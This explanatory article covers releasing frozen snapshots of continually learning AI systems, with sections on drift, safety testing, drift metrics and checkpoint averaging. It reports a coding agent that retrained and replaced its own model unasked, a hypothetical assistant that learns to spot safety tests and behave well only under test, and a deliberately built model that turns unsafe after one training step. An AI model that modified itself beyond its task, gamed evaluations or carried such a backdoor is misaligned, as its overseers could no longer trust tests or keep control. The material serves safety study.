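# Releasing fixed snapshots of AI systems that keep learning

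## AI systems that keep learning, and why release a snapshot

A continually learning AI system is one that people use while training continues to change its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. A developer can save a fixed copy of the weights at one moment, check it and release it to outsiders while the original keeps learning. The copy chosen for release is called a snapshot, and the original is called the live system. As of late 2026, this is still a proposal for the most capable models, though some firms already release copies from training loops that keep running.

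A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a network of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that controls how strongly activity in one unit affects another. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in Transformer, describes learning as a change in these weights. The weights start out random. Training feeds the network large amounts of text and many tasks, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint loaded onto another machine is a working model, and the training run that produced it can continue, so a developer can release a copy while still training the original.

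### Train, freeze, test, release

Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights, so the model the testers examine is the model the users get. To release a new version, the company gathers feedback, trains the new version away from the users, tests it, and then replaces the old one. Claude can recall facts about a user without any change to its weights because, as Transformer points out, the software looks those facts up in a separate database.

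Continual learning merges these steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Programmers accept some of its suggestions, reject others and correct a few, and every reaction changes CodeBot's weights. These reactions make up its learning stream, the sequence of interactions and data from which a live system learns. By month six, CodeBot's weights differ from those it had in month one and from those the testers examined, so the test results describe an earlier version of the system. The resulting change in behaviour is called drift.

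People still want AI systems that keep learning because frozen ones go out of date and can't learn from corrections. A frozen CodeBot trained in January has no knowledge of a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake however often a team corrects it. The main technical obstacle to continued learning is catastrophic forgetting. New training changes the same weights that store what a network already knows, so learning one thing can erase another, often suddenly. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. It can also weaken safety training, because whatever makes CodeBot refuse to write malware is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of programming.

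### Where a system keeps what it learns

People use the term continual learning for several mechanisms. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper of May 2026, sort them into three levels by the thing that changes:

- **Learning within a session.** Earlier messages stay in the context window, the text a model takes in before it answers, and affect later answers until the session ends.
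- **Learning in an external store.** The system writes notes, files or instructions to a store outside the model and reads them in later sessions. Chatbot memory works like this.
- **Learning in the weights.** Experience changes the model's own parameters, and the change lasts across sessions.

The weights stay fixed in the first two cases, and both are already common in commercial products. Real systems can combine all three.

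The paper also defines "frozen" formally. In its notation, z(s, t) is the internal state of a system after turn t of session s, which can include earlier messages, stored memories and weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z(s, t), x), so the same question can get a different spread of answers if the state changes. In a frozen system the state always equals its starting value, z(0, 0), so every user gets the same distribution for a given input every day. A snapshot is frozen in a weaker sense, because only its weights are fixed. The developer may well offer it with a memory feature, and the system then keeps learning within sessions and through its stored memories.

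Learning in the weights makes snapshots a hard problem because what the system learns there is so difficult to remove. A developer can delete a harmful document from an external store, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the parameters themselves, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says nobody knows how to do this reliably.

People disagree about whether AI systems need to learn by updating their weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that memory and context can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It adds that updating weights at runtime usually causes catastrophic forgetting or changes very little, because the system has so little useful data to learn from. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues for weight updates on the grounds that context windows are limited and retrieving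 the right note from millions of words is hard. It also argues that a model that learns only from its context is probably recombining ideas it already has, while changing the weights might let it form new ones. If memory and context do turn out to be enough, most of what a company's system learns will be in files that staff can read and that a copy of the weights won't include, which would make the snapshot problem much smaller.

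### The proposal and the reasons for it

A participant in a 2026 online forum discussion gave an early statement of the proposal. The participant thought a company could probably keep an expensive, continually learning system running for its own staff, provided that people kept checking its quality and correcting its behaviour as it changed. Learning without such supervision seemed to be an unsolved problem. The company might still give outsiders access to frozen snapshots after a suitable delay, but only if it believed that no secrets would leak. The participant considered a model that had learned secrets too risky to share at all.

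The discussion began with a rumour that continual learning had been achieved privately. Another participant said the X account behind it was notorious for making things up, so the thread is no evidence that such a system existed. The proposal doesn't depend on the rumour being true, but it leaves much open, including how long the delay should be and how a company would find out that its model holds no secrets. The delay runs from the cut-off, after which nothing in the learning stream can have affected the snapshot, to the first use by outsiders.

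The main reason to release a snapshot rather than let outsiders talk to the live system is testing. Current safety tests are designed for a system that doesn't change. A snapshot stays fixed, and the developer can spend as long testing it as necessary.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 research series on language-model agents, lists the loss of a "last-mover advantage" among the main risks of continual learning. Today's safety measures benefit from being applied after most of the learning is over. In a system that keeps learning, later learning may undo them. A developer who freezes a copy can apply safety training after the cut-off and know that no later learning will overwrite it.

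Transformer warns that if every piece of feedback changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. Users can't change a snapshot this way because it doesn't learn from them, though they can still try to talk it into misbehaving.

Cost is another reason to release a snapshot, which gives every user the same weights. Providers keep the price of an answer down by running requests from many users through one shared set of weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that a separate, changing set for each user would prevent this.

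The outsiders give up the system's ability to learn. A released CodeBot snapshot will repeat its mistakes, as a conventional model would, until the developer releases a newer one.

### Two kinds of live system

The proposal assumes a company that keeps a learner for its own work, known as internal deployment, and occasionally releases a snapshot. The fullest description of this arrangement is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. In it, a company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that is "built to never really finish training". OpenBrain trains it almost continuously on a growing collection of games, coding challenges and research tasks, and updates its weights every day using data that the previous day's version produced. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 publicly and uses it for AI research.

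The scenario is less useful on how outsiders might get access. In the story, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July 2027. It is less capable than the in-house Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much to run. External evaluators receive it a week before release. Their preliminary results suggest that it's extremely dangerous, because one of them trained it further on public data about biological weapons and got alarmingly good instructions from it. The story doesn't describe Agent-3-mini as a frozen copy of the in-house model. So *AI 2027* depicts the kind of live system that the proposal is about, but a different way of releasing a model from it.

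In the other arrangement, the product learns from its users and every new version ships to them, as happens with models in the coding tool Cursor. Such a product absorbs its customers' secrets and may pass something from one customer to another, whereas an in-house learner absorbs the company's own code, plans and unpublished research. A company that releases two snapshots a year has time to review each one at length, while a product team that ships every few hours or days has to automate most of its checks.

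Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count every product of this sort as a continual learner. They exclude new versions that a provider releases, because the released system doesn't adapt by itself. That is right from a user's perspective, since the weights don't change between versions. But the training loop behind the product keeps updating the model, and that loop matters most to anyone deciding what to release.

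*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a possible arrangement between the two, in which companies pay for custom checkpoints that a provider keeps updating from their code, internal documents and staff messages. Because each system serves the same organisation it learns from, secrets are less of a concern as long as the checkpoint stays inside that organisation. However, a junior employee could still get it to reveal information meant only for the directors.

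### How far learning in the weights had come by late 2026

People at the leading laboratories have mostly made predictions. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither statement means that Anthropic runs a model that keeps learning. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same research series as the piece on last-mover advantage, still describes continual learning as a capability that "largely doesn't exist yet" in large language models.

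Google has published designs for AI systems that keep learning. Its Titans architecture, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger model. The module changes its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the larger model stays fixed. A successor called Hope can update almost all of its parameters, some quickly and others slowly, so that the slow ones can retain older knowledge. The largest Titans experiment used 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, both tiny by commercial standards. Jeff Dean of Google has said that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work behind Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

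*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) provides the most useful evidence on how a live system might behave. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley compared eight update methods on the same small open model, Qwen3-8B. Some of the methods edit the model's instructions, some change its weights, and some compress what it has read.

In one test, the team gave the model 500 training examples in each of three unrelated subjects, one subject after another (using software tools, financial questions, then biology), and kept measuring its accuracy on all three. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once training on biology began. SDFT, which changes the model's weights but pulls each new version towards the answers of the previous one, was the only method to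 finish with all three scores at or above their starting level.

SDFT did badly at updating facts. After the model was trained on the new versions of facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, its score on facts that had *not* changed fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO, which rewards the model for correct answers, taught it new facts without that damage. But when the task was to predict share prices from company filings, where the reward is mostly noise, GRPO made the model worse at predicting prices in years it had not yet trained on, while SDFT made it better.

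No method performed best everywhere. The team tested only one small model and warns that larger ones may behave differently, so the ranking of methods is tentative. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a live system can get worse in one area while improving in another. Which area suffers depends on the update method and the data the system happens to receive. A developer choosing a checkpoint to release therefore can't assume that the newest is the best.

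More recent work needs no training run. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues published a method that lets a model edit its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main experiment. A model with 27 billion parameters examined its failures on maths problems and found an internal direction, roughly a pattern of activity, that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of space. It then weakened that direction in its weights, and its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had never seen. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) mentions another test, in which the researchers gave the model a broken version to repair.

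Repairs like these, made in separate editing sessions, fall far short of months of learning on the job. But if live systems come to edit themselves this way, a log of training runs will no longer be enough to reconstruct how a snapshot got its weights.

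## How a snapshot differs from the live system

A live system contains more than its weights. CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, would also need notes on its users' projects, an index for searching their code, permission to run programs, standing instructions, and filters that block some requests. A developer who copies the weights has to decide separately what to do with each of the other parts.

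| Part | Role in the live system | At release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | Go in, fixed |
| Optimiser state | Guides the next training step | Stays behind |
| Adapters | Add small sets of trainable weights to a base model | The chosen ones go in, fixed |
| Memory store | Holds notes and files from past sessions | Stays behind; outsiders start with an empty one |
| Search index | Lets the system look up documents | Stays behind; the developer builds a new one from documents outsiders may see |
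| Tools and permissions | Let the system act on other machines | The developer substitutes a narrower set |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before each conversation | The developer writes a new one |
| Filters | Check requests and answers | The developer refits or replaces them |

A snapshot needs only the model's weights, and saving them without the optimiser state is established practice. The optimiser is the part of the training software that sets how far each weight moves. The state of Adam, a common optimiser, includes two running averages for each weight, based on recent training steps. According to PyTorch, a widely used training library, developers must save the optimiser state along with the weights if they want to resume training. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, the instructions for a commercial training service, describes one command that saves both and another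 that saves only the weights, for people who just want to use the model.

Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook with your own changes on it. The developer can merge the adapter into the base model to get one standalone set of weights, or keep it as a separate file that loads on top. If a live system has an adapter for each team, what outsiders get depends on which adapters the developer includes in the snapshot. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a registry that records where each adapter came from and lets the developer return to an earlier one.

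The other rows describe what the proposal implies. The snapshot would leave out the in-house memory and tools, because the memory is full of company business and the tools reach company machines. Removing them also changes how the system behaves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that memory, tool rules and workflows can alter behaviour while the weights stay the same, and recommends testing the exact configuration that will be used. Staff who have worked with the live system for months may therefore misjudge the snapshot, because they are used to a system with notes that outsiders won't get.

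Companies already change the filters without changing the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. But some filters can't simply be moved from one version of a model to the next. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines filters that read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text internally. Such a filter works across versions only if they represent the same text in roughly the same way, and it failed badly when the researchers shifted the numbers. The shifts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how soon an ordinary update would break a filter, but it is still a good reason to refit the filter for each snapshot.

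### What freezing secures

A snapshot gives outsiders the same weights that the testers examined, as long as the weights don't change after the final tests. A developer who tests a checkpoint and then gives it more safety training has to test it again. The released system must also have no way to write to its own weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent with access to training tools that retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had asked it to.

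Freezing also lets testers repeat a result, because the probability of each answer to a given question stays the same. Testers can estimate those probabilities by asking a snapshot the same question a thousand times, whereas a live system's weights may change between the first answer and the last. A snapshot's individual answers still vary, because models generate text partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites earlier work in which unchanged versions of OpenAI models disagreed with their own previous answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

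A snapshot doesn't learn from the tests run on it. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model that keeps learning may adapt to any test its developer runs repeatedly, because the test becomes part of what it learns from. To prevent later snapshots from adapting to the tests, the developer has to keep test transcripts out of the data the live system learns from. Outsiders' conversations can likewise influence the next snapshot if the company feeds them to the live system.

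### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses CodeBot to show what happens to test results when a system isn't frozen. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. Then it learns from its users for six months.

Some users are security researchers with good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities through these conversations. Others object when it refuses a request, saying that they need the code to test their own defences. Many are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that users who push back are usually legitimate, and it gives in more often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic phrasing of safety tests and become more cautious when it sees it. Without anyone attacking the system, CodeBot has become more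 skilled and less reluctant than the version that was tested, and repeating the tests might not reveal the difference.

Real training has had side effects like those in the CodeBot thought experiment. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to bring up goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational style. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87% to 79%. With only 35 test requests, that drop could be chance. But Qi and colleagues had already found in 2024 that harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

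A snapshot solves only part of CodeBot's problem. Fresh tests of the snapshot can reveal the new hacking skill and the weaker refusals, because they test the current weights. But if CodeBot learned to recognise tests before the cut-off, the snapshot can recognise them too and may behave well only during tests. Testers can also miss other faults. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that an unsafe update can lie dormant until a later task triggers it, so a run without visible harm doesn't prove that the system is safe.

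### What still changes in a snapshot

The internal state, which Pacchiardi and colleagues write as z, can be split into the weights θ, the stored memories m and the current context c, so that z = (θ, m, c). After each turn, an update rule computes the next state from the input, the answer and any feedback. In a live system, all three parts can change. Freezing fixes the weights at a value θ*, and the snapshot then draws its answer to an input x from p(· | θ*, m, c, x).

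At the start of a first session, m and c are the same for everyone, so every user faces the same probabilities. After that, m and c can grow with use, and the snapshot's behaviour can change noticeably. Models often become less accurate as their context fills up, and a long conversation can make them less likely to refuse requests.

The evidence suggests that context changes a model less deeply than training does. Kaplan tested whether Qwen would take more resources or access than its task required. After training on 6,000 subtly harmful medical answers, it gave the acceptable reply 84.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% after training on correct ones. He then gave the untrained model a conversation containing 100 medical exchanges, written as if it had given the answers itself. Whether those answers were harmful or correct made little or no difference, and the test would probably have detected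 a change of 2.5 percentage points. However, the comparison is uneven because 100 exchanges is far less material than 6,000.

A more certain advantage of keeping changes out of the weights is that a user or developer can delete the memories, start a new session and get back the system the testers examined. Resetting a live system in this way requires loading an old checkpoint, which discards everything the system has learned since.

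### Testing a system that keeps learning

Releasing a snapshot does not help the staff who keep using the live system. Ideally, somebody would test that system after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. They propose testing trajectories instead, meaning how a system's behaviour changes as it learns.

The state has far too many dimensions to follow, so a behavioural profile summarises what the system can do and what it tends to do. Specific facts and available tools are kept separate, because no general trait would show that a system has memorised a customer's billing record.

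In the first stage of testing, evaluators let copies of the system learn in parallel over many sessions in a sandbox, a closed environment. The evaluators write some of the inputs, simulated users who react to the system's answers supply others, and in some runs the system chooses what to do next. At intervals the evaluators switch the learning off, measure the profile of what is in effect a snapshot, and switch the learning on again. In the second stage, they use the records to train a monitor that takes the current state and the upcoming inputs and forecasts the resulting profile, for example whether the refusal rate will fall below some limit. The forecast should include an estimate of its uncertainty.

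Forecasts of this kind could fail for the same reason that long-range weather forecasts do. In a chaotic system, a small difference δ₀ between two starting states grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where t is time and λ measures how fast the paths separate. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, at about t = ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ. If λ is 0.5 per week and the initial error is a hundredth of the tolerable one, the forecast lasts about nine weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends it to only about fourteen weeks.

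The sandbox runs might also miss whole regions of behaviour. An attractor is a state, or a group of states, in which a system tends to settle. A system can have several, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it afterwards. A hundred sandbox runs could all settle into good behaviour even if a rare series of inputs would push the system into something much worse. No number of good runs can therefore rule out a bad attractor, though a single bad run would prove that one exists.

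It is an open question whether large models that learn in their weights behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue by analogy with other systems and have not measured this in large models. They suggest designing the learning process so that the obstacles don't arise. The update rule could draw nearby states together rather than push them apart, the developer could limit how much a system learns before the next check, and an automatic circuit-breaker could pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

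A snapshot's weights are fixed, so no one has to predict how they will change. Its behavior is still somewhat unpredictable because its context and memory can change, and an early exchange can lock a long conversation into a pattern. The live system has this problem too, and its weights also keep changing. The staff who use it have probably given it wider permissions than any outsider would get.

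### What freezing costs

Like any frozen model, a snapshot keeps repeating the same mistakes, and its knowledge goes out of date. Claude Opus 5's knowledge, for example, ends in May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so the model depends on search results or its users for anything later.

*Position* (2026) argues that trial-and-error learners should keep learning after release. It draws the performance of a periodically retrained system as a sawtooth, slipping as the world changes and jumping when the next version arrives. Users of snapshots should expect the same pattern, with performance slipping further when releases are further apart.

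Giving a snapshot memory features doesn't yet make up for its inability to keep learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems built on leading models improve with experience across a range of realistic tasks. The systems often read too much into their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned. Dedicated memory systems did worse than leaving the earlier work in the context.

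Releasing a snapshot also has a drawback for the developer, because the test results stay valid for the snapshot but become a less reliable guide to the live system with every update. In the worst case, a single update can make them useless for this. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of questioning can certify how a model will behave after one more training step.

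The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. Suppose part of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves every answer the same because W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x. But a training step changes the two matrices separately, and its effect depends on A. Somebody who chooses A carefully can make the network give a forbidden answer after one harmless-looking training step, and nobody can detect this by asking the network questions before that step.

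Bakman and colleagues also built such models, using a different method. They trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to behave well before an update and badly after it. Before the update, 95% of its answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, were safe. After one training step on 32 ordinary instructions, only 9% were. The original model stayed at about 97% after the same step. A step on school maths problems left the modified model mostly safe, so the change in behaviour depended partly on the training data.

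The researchers built this flaw deliberately, and they don't claim that it arises in normal training. The unmodified models suggest that an ordinary live system won't fail suddenly. But a developer can't assume that last month's results still apply, and has to measure how much the live system has changed.

### Measuring the distance between the two

One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Let P(y) be the probability that the snapshot gives answer y to some prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the live system does. Then

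D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two systems have the same probabilities and positive otherwise. A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so in practice a developer might sort them into a few types, such as refusing and complying, and estimate the probabilities by asking many times. The prompts have to be the same each time.

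Suppose that the CodeBot snapshot refuses a request for ransomware 95% of the time, and the live system 80% of the time. For this prompt

D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.163 − 0.069 = 0.094.

Swapping the two systems gives about 0.140, so the developer has to choose one order and use it every time. If the set also contains 99 prompts on which nothing has changed, the average falls to 0.0009, which looks like no drift, although the live system now writes ransomware four times as often. Because the average can hide a dangerous change, a developer should also look at the most dangerous prompts separately.

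In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour before and after harmful training. The overall score didn't change, although the model's self-interest and its acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted.

*RADE* (2026) uses a simpler statistic, the share of a fixed set of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the outcome differs on 6 of 200 requests, the drift is 3%. The number doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions, so somebody has to read the 6 cases. It also misses a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, because both count as answering.

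A 3% difference may be only noise, because an unchanged model often answers the same question differently. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, in which he samples the same model twice and checks that the measured drift is close to zero. He also calculates the smallest change his test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen when the model reasoned before answering, and 6.5 points or more when it didn't. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

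Turning reasoning on or off can affect whether a test detects drift, as well as the test's precision. Kaplan trained Qwen on medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct ones. With reasoning on, the difference in self-interest was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a drop of 30 points. Readings of the model's internal activity rose steadily with the share of harmful data. Kaplan tested only two small models and caused the drift on purpose, but his advice to test with reasoning both on and off is easy to follow.

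A developer has the weights of both the snapshot and the live system, so it can compare their internals as well as their answers. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing safety drift, locates the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and shows where in the model that pattern has changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that checks like this could run after every batch of updates and catch damage before it affects behaviour, but it says that mature tools for tracking such patterns as a model learns don't exist yet.

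The developer's choice of which version to compare against also matters. If the system changes negligibly each day, daily comparisons may never raise an alarm, even though the total change over six months is large. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, avoids this by scoring every update against the version originally in use and counting the cases that got worse. For a live system, the natural reference is the latest snapshot, because it is the last version to go through a full set of tests.

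### Bounded and unbounded updates

How far a live system can move from its last tested version depends on what its updates are allowed to change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if they can take a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that the developer tested. Bounded updates can move it only a limited distance. The difference is one of degree. It also matters whether people can read the updates, as they can with a text file of lessons learned but not with a change to millions of weights.

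*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a protective layer that surrounds a language model and improves by studying the model's failures. Learning can change only two text files, a list of rules and a safety prompt. Each update must be one of seven permitted kinds, such as adding a pattern to look for. A new passage can have at most 500 characters and must not contain phrases like "always comply", and the whole safety prompt must stay below 6,000 characters. The software saves each accepted update as a new version, along with the reason for it, and undoes each rejected one exactly.

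Setting a bound for weights is much harder. A developer could limit how far they move, but Bakman and colleagues' sabotaged model went from safe to unsafe in one small step, so a small change in weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting the measurable distance from the tested version and automatically re-evaluating the system when it exceeds those limits. Nobody has yet worked out what the limits should be.

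*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* tentatively predicts that companies will keep learners with unbounded, unreadable updates mostly in-house, if competition and regulation allow it, and will release snapshots about as often as they can test them thoroughly. But others will probably release open-source learners with unbounded updates eventually, and if those are much more capable than bounded ones, companies may decide to sell the live system after all.

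## Taking a snapshot from a system that is still training

The quickest way to take a snapshot is to copy the live system's latest weights, test them briefly and ship them. Cursor, the company behind the coding tool of that name, does this several times a day. A developer with weeks rather than hours can get a better copy in five steps:

1. Fix the cut-off.
2. Record what the live system had learned from by then.
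3. Save the weights and the optimiser state.
4. Finish the copy on a separate branch while the live system goes on learning.
5. Choose among the candidate copies and test the winner again.

Language model developers already save, branch and choose this way during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the evidence on finishing a copy comes from that stage. A live system that learns from rewards may respond differently, so the full procedure is still a proposal for such systems.

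### The cut-off and the data record

A live system collects experience at one time and trains on it at another, so the time of a snapshot doesn't by itself determine the cut-off. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1*, from August 2026, describes software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that got a high reward. Some copies of the model attempt tasks continuously and put each finished attempt into a buffer. The trainer takes attempts from the buffer and uses them to update the weights. In one run with a 744-billion-parameter model, a training step took about 4.5 minutes, and the copies attempting tasks were on average 1.7 steps, or nearly 8 minutes, behind the trainer.

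When the developer saves a checkpoint, some finished attempts haven't yet affected the weights, so the record has to list only what the trainer used, not everything the system collected. To get a cut-off at midnight on Friday, the developer saves the last checkpoint before the trainer uses anything newer.

If the branch trains on examples from the following week, or the developer averages in a later checkpoint, the cut-off moves to the date of the newest material involved. Choosing among 20 finished candidates by users' later reactions also adds information, but at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is far too little to carry a secret document.

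The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese project's open language models, is a good example of how to record training data. It gives the size of every source of pretraining data and how heavily the developers sampled it in each of two phases. For example, they used a code collection called The Stack only in the first phase and replaced it with its successor in the second. A live system would need a finer record, with the date of each interaction, the version of the weights that produced it, the reward it received, and everything the branch trained on afterwards. Without that record, anyone who later searches for secrets has to start from the weights alone.

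### Why weights saved in mid-training are not at their best

At each training step the software measures the model's error on a batch of examples, called the loss, and estimates the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the gradient. It then moves the weights θ the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ,

where gₜ is the estimated gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One batch is a small sample, so the estimate is noisy. With a high learning rate the model learns fast but keeps overshooting, and a checkpoint catches it somewhere in mid-swing.

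*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a steep-sided valley with a river that slopes gently along the bottom. Lasting progress is movement down the river. A high learning rate moves the weights downriver quickly but also bounces them between the hillsides, so the measured loss stays high and hides that progress. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle near the river.

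A simple calculation shows how much the swinging costs. Take one steep direction, let x be the distance from the valley floor, and let the extra loss be ½hx², where h measures the steepness. With noise εₜ of variance σ² in the gradient, each step gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(hxₜ + εₜ).

After many steps, the variance of x settles at ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). If ηh is small, the average extra loss settles at about ησ²/4. This loss is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine-tenths of it.

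Real loss surfaces are more complicated, but Wen and colleagues found signs of the same shape in language models. They took two checkpoints from the high-rate phase and measured the loss at points along the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two opposite hillsides. It decreased smoothly between two checkpoints from the phase when the rate was falling.

Lowering the learning rate near the end of training makes a modest but worthwhile improvement to the finished model. In *IMU-1* (2026), a study of small language models, a run with a constant learning rate ended with a loss of 3.188, and one that lowered the rate over the last fifth of training reached 3.125.

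### Lowering the learning rate on a branch

Developers used to lower the rate gradually over the whole run, usually along a cosine curve, which forced them to decide in advance when training would end. A live system has no planned end. *MiniCPM* (2024) introduced a schedule better suited to it, called warmup-stable-decay. If s is the current step, the learning rate is

- η · s/W during the warmup, up to step W;
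- η during the stable phase, from W to T;
- η · f(s − T) during the decay, from T to S,

where f falls from 1 towards 0. The stable phase can go on indefinitely, and the developer can start a decay from any point in it.

The LLM-jp-4 developers did this on a large scale. Whenever they needed a finished checkpoint, they forked the run, lowered the rate to zero on the fork, and let the main run continue at the full rate. Their decay function was

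f = 1 − √((s − T)/(S − T)),

which halves the rate a quarter of the way through the decay and leaves 29% of it at the midpoint. They took three such branches from the first phase of their 8-billion-parameter model, ending after about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Test scores rose quickly on each branch as soon as the decay began. Image generators allow the same trick. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) describes several 40,000-step branches from different late checkpoints of one constant-rate run, each lowering the rate a hundredfold along a cosine curve.

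Studies disagree about how long the decay should last. *MiniCPM* found that 10% of the training tokens was enough and 2.5% was too little. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a 5% decay nearly matched a cosine schedule on a run of 20 billion tokens. *IMU-1* needed 20%, and its 10% decay ended with a higher loss than no decay at all. That odd result is a reason not to rely on small differences between these figures. A percentage of the whole run also means little for a system that trains for years. The LLM-jp-4 developers made every branch in the model's first phase 100,000 steps long, which was about 10% of the run at the first branch and 3% at the third. The developer of a live system will have to measure the right length for that system.

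The choice of training data matters more on the branch than elsewhere. *MiniCPM* found that models did better when they were trained on high-quality text and examples of good answers during the decay than when they were trained on such answers only afterwards. A developer can prepare the copy for outsiders this way, as long as the branch data comes from before the cut-off or from outside the learning stream.

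Normally the developer doesn't carry the branch's progress back into the main run. Wen and colleagues propose resuming the main run from the decayed copy at the full learning rate. For models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, this gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing. But with a live system, whatever the developer trained into the snapshot, including extra caution for outsiders, would also end up in the in-house system.

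### Averaging several checkpoints

A decay costs training time. For LLM-jp-4's smaller model, each first-phase branch took about 210 billion tokens. Averaging costs almost nothing. If successive checkpoints lie on different sides of the valley, their average should lie nearer the river. *Extra-Merge* (2026) gives the general form for n checkpoints saved τ steps apart:

θ_avg = w₀θₜ + w₁θₜ₋τ + … + wₙ₋₁θₜ₋₍ₙ₋₁₎τ,

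where the w's add up to 1. In its test on a 124-million-parameter model with eight checkpoints, equal w's gave a lower and steadier loss than schemes that favour recent checkpoints.

In the simple valley above, averaging n independent positions divides the extra loss by n. Checkpoints saved too close together aren't independent, because the weights haven't had time to swing across the valley. Consistent with this, Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023) found in *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* that averaging helps most when the learning rate is high and the checkpoints are far apart. But older checkpoints are further back along the river, so averaging over a very long window loses some of what the system has recently learned.

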